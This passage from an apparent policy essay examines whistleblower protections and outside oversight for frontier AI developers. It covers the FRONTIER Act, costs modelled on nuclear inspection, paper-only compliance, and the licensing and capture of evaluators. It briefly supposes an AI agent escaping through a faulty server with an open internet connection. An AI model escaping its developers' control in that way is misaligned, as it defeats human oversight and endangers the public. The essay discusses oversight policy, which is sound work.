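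Companies whose main assets are digital files have reason to worry about trade secrets. An internal program doesn't disclose anything outside the company, and an outside office rarely needs the files. Maya, for example, can describe the faulty server without sending anyone the model. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure method for submitting evaluators' reports and a process for protecting trade secrets. Employee reports would need the same protections.

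Because there are few frontier developers, a whistleblower will have a harder time finding another job, and her next employer may have heard about her. A published count of complaints could also identify her if only five people worked on the project. If Maya leaves, as defenders of the present system might suggest a skilled AI researcher can, her internet connection stays open and the company loses the person who knows about it. The House version of the whistleblower bill, whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would help with part of the problem by forbidding blacklisting and retaliation after employment. Having few companies also makes oversight cheaper. Placing two resident inspectors at each of the accord's six signatories, as at a nuclear plant, would take only 12 people.

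The cost depends on how much of the nuclear regime a law copies. LawAI points out that a ban on retaliation doesn't require a company to do anything new or delay a product. A full program with 40 employees, about as many as Millstone had, would cost $20 million a year at $500,000 each. The FRONTIER Act would require an outside evaluator only at companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and for them $20 million would be at most 0.6 percent of average annual AI spending. A delayed release could cost far more, which is a good reason to set time limits on holds. For a company just above the California law's threshold, a shared program like the one at Hanford might make more sense.

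A more serious problem is that developers could comply only on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75 percent for its "speak-up culture" based on two quoted promises to employees, while calling them "fairly light on details". A company could earn that score even if none of its employees trusted it.

Auditors could avoid this mistake by talking to staff. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that auditors assess developers' safety culture, including employees' attitudes, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's site visits to nuclear facilities. At AI companies, the auditor should choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without managers present. The results would also need to have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers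 "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Bogen also co-wrote a paper that warns of "capture", in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large firms from smaller competitors. Evaluators who depend on a handful of wealthy clients are at risk of capture. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to disclose their funding, and Congress's audit agency would report on their independence every year. Evaluators could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

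That last rule would give evaluators a strong reason to listen to employees. If Maya told an evaluator about the server and the evaluator left the problem out of its report, it could lose its licence if an agent later escaped. But Maya would need to know she could contact the evaluator, and the law would have to protect her for doing so.
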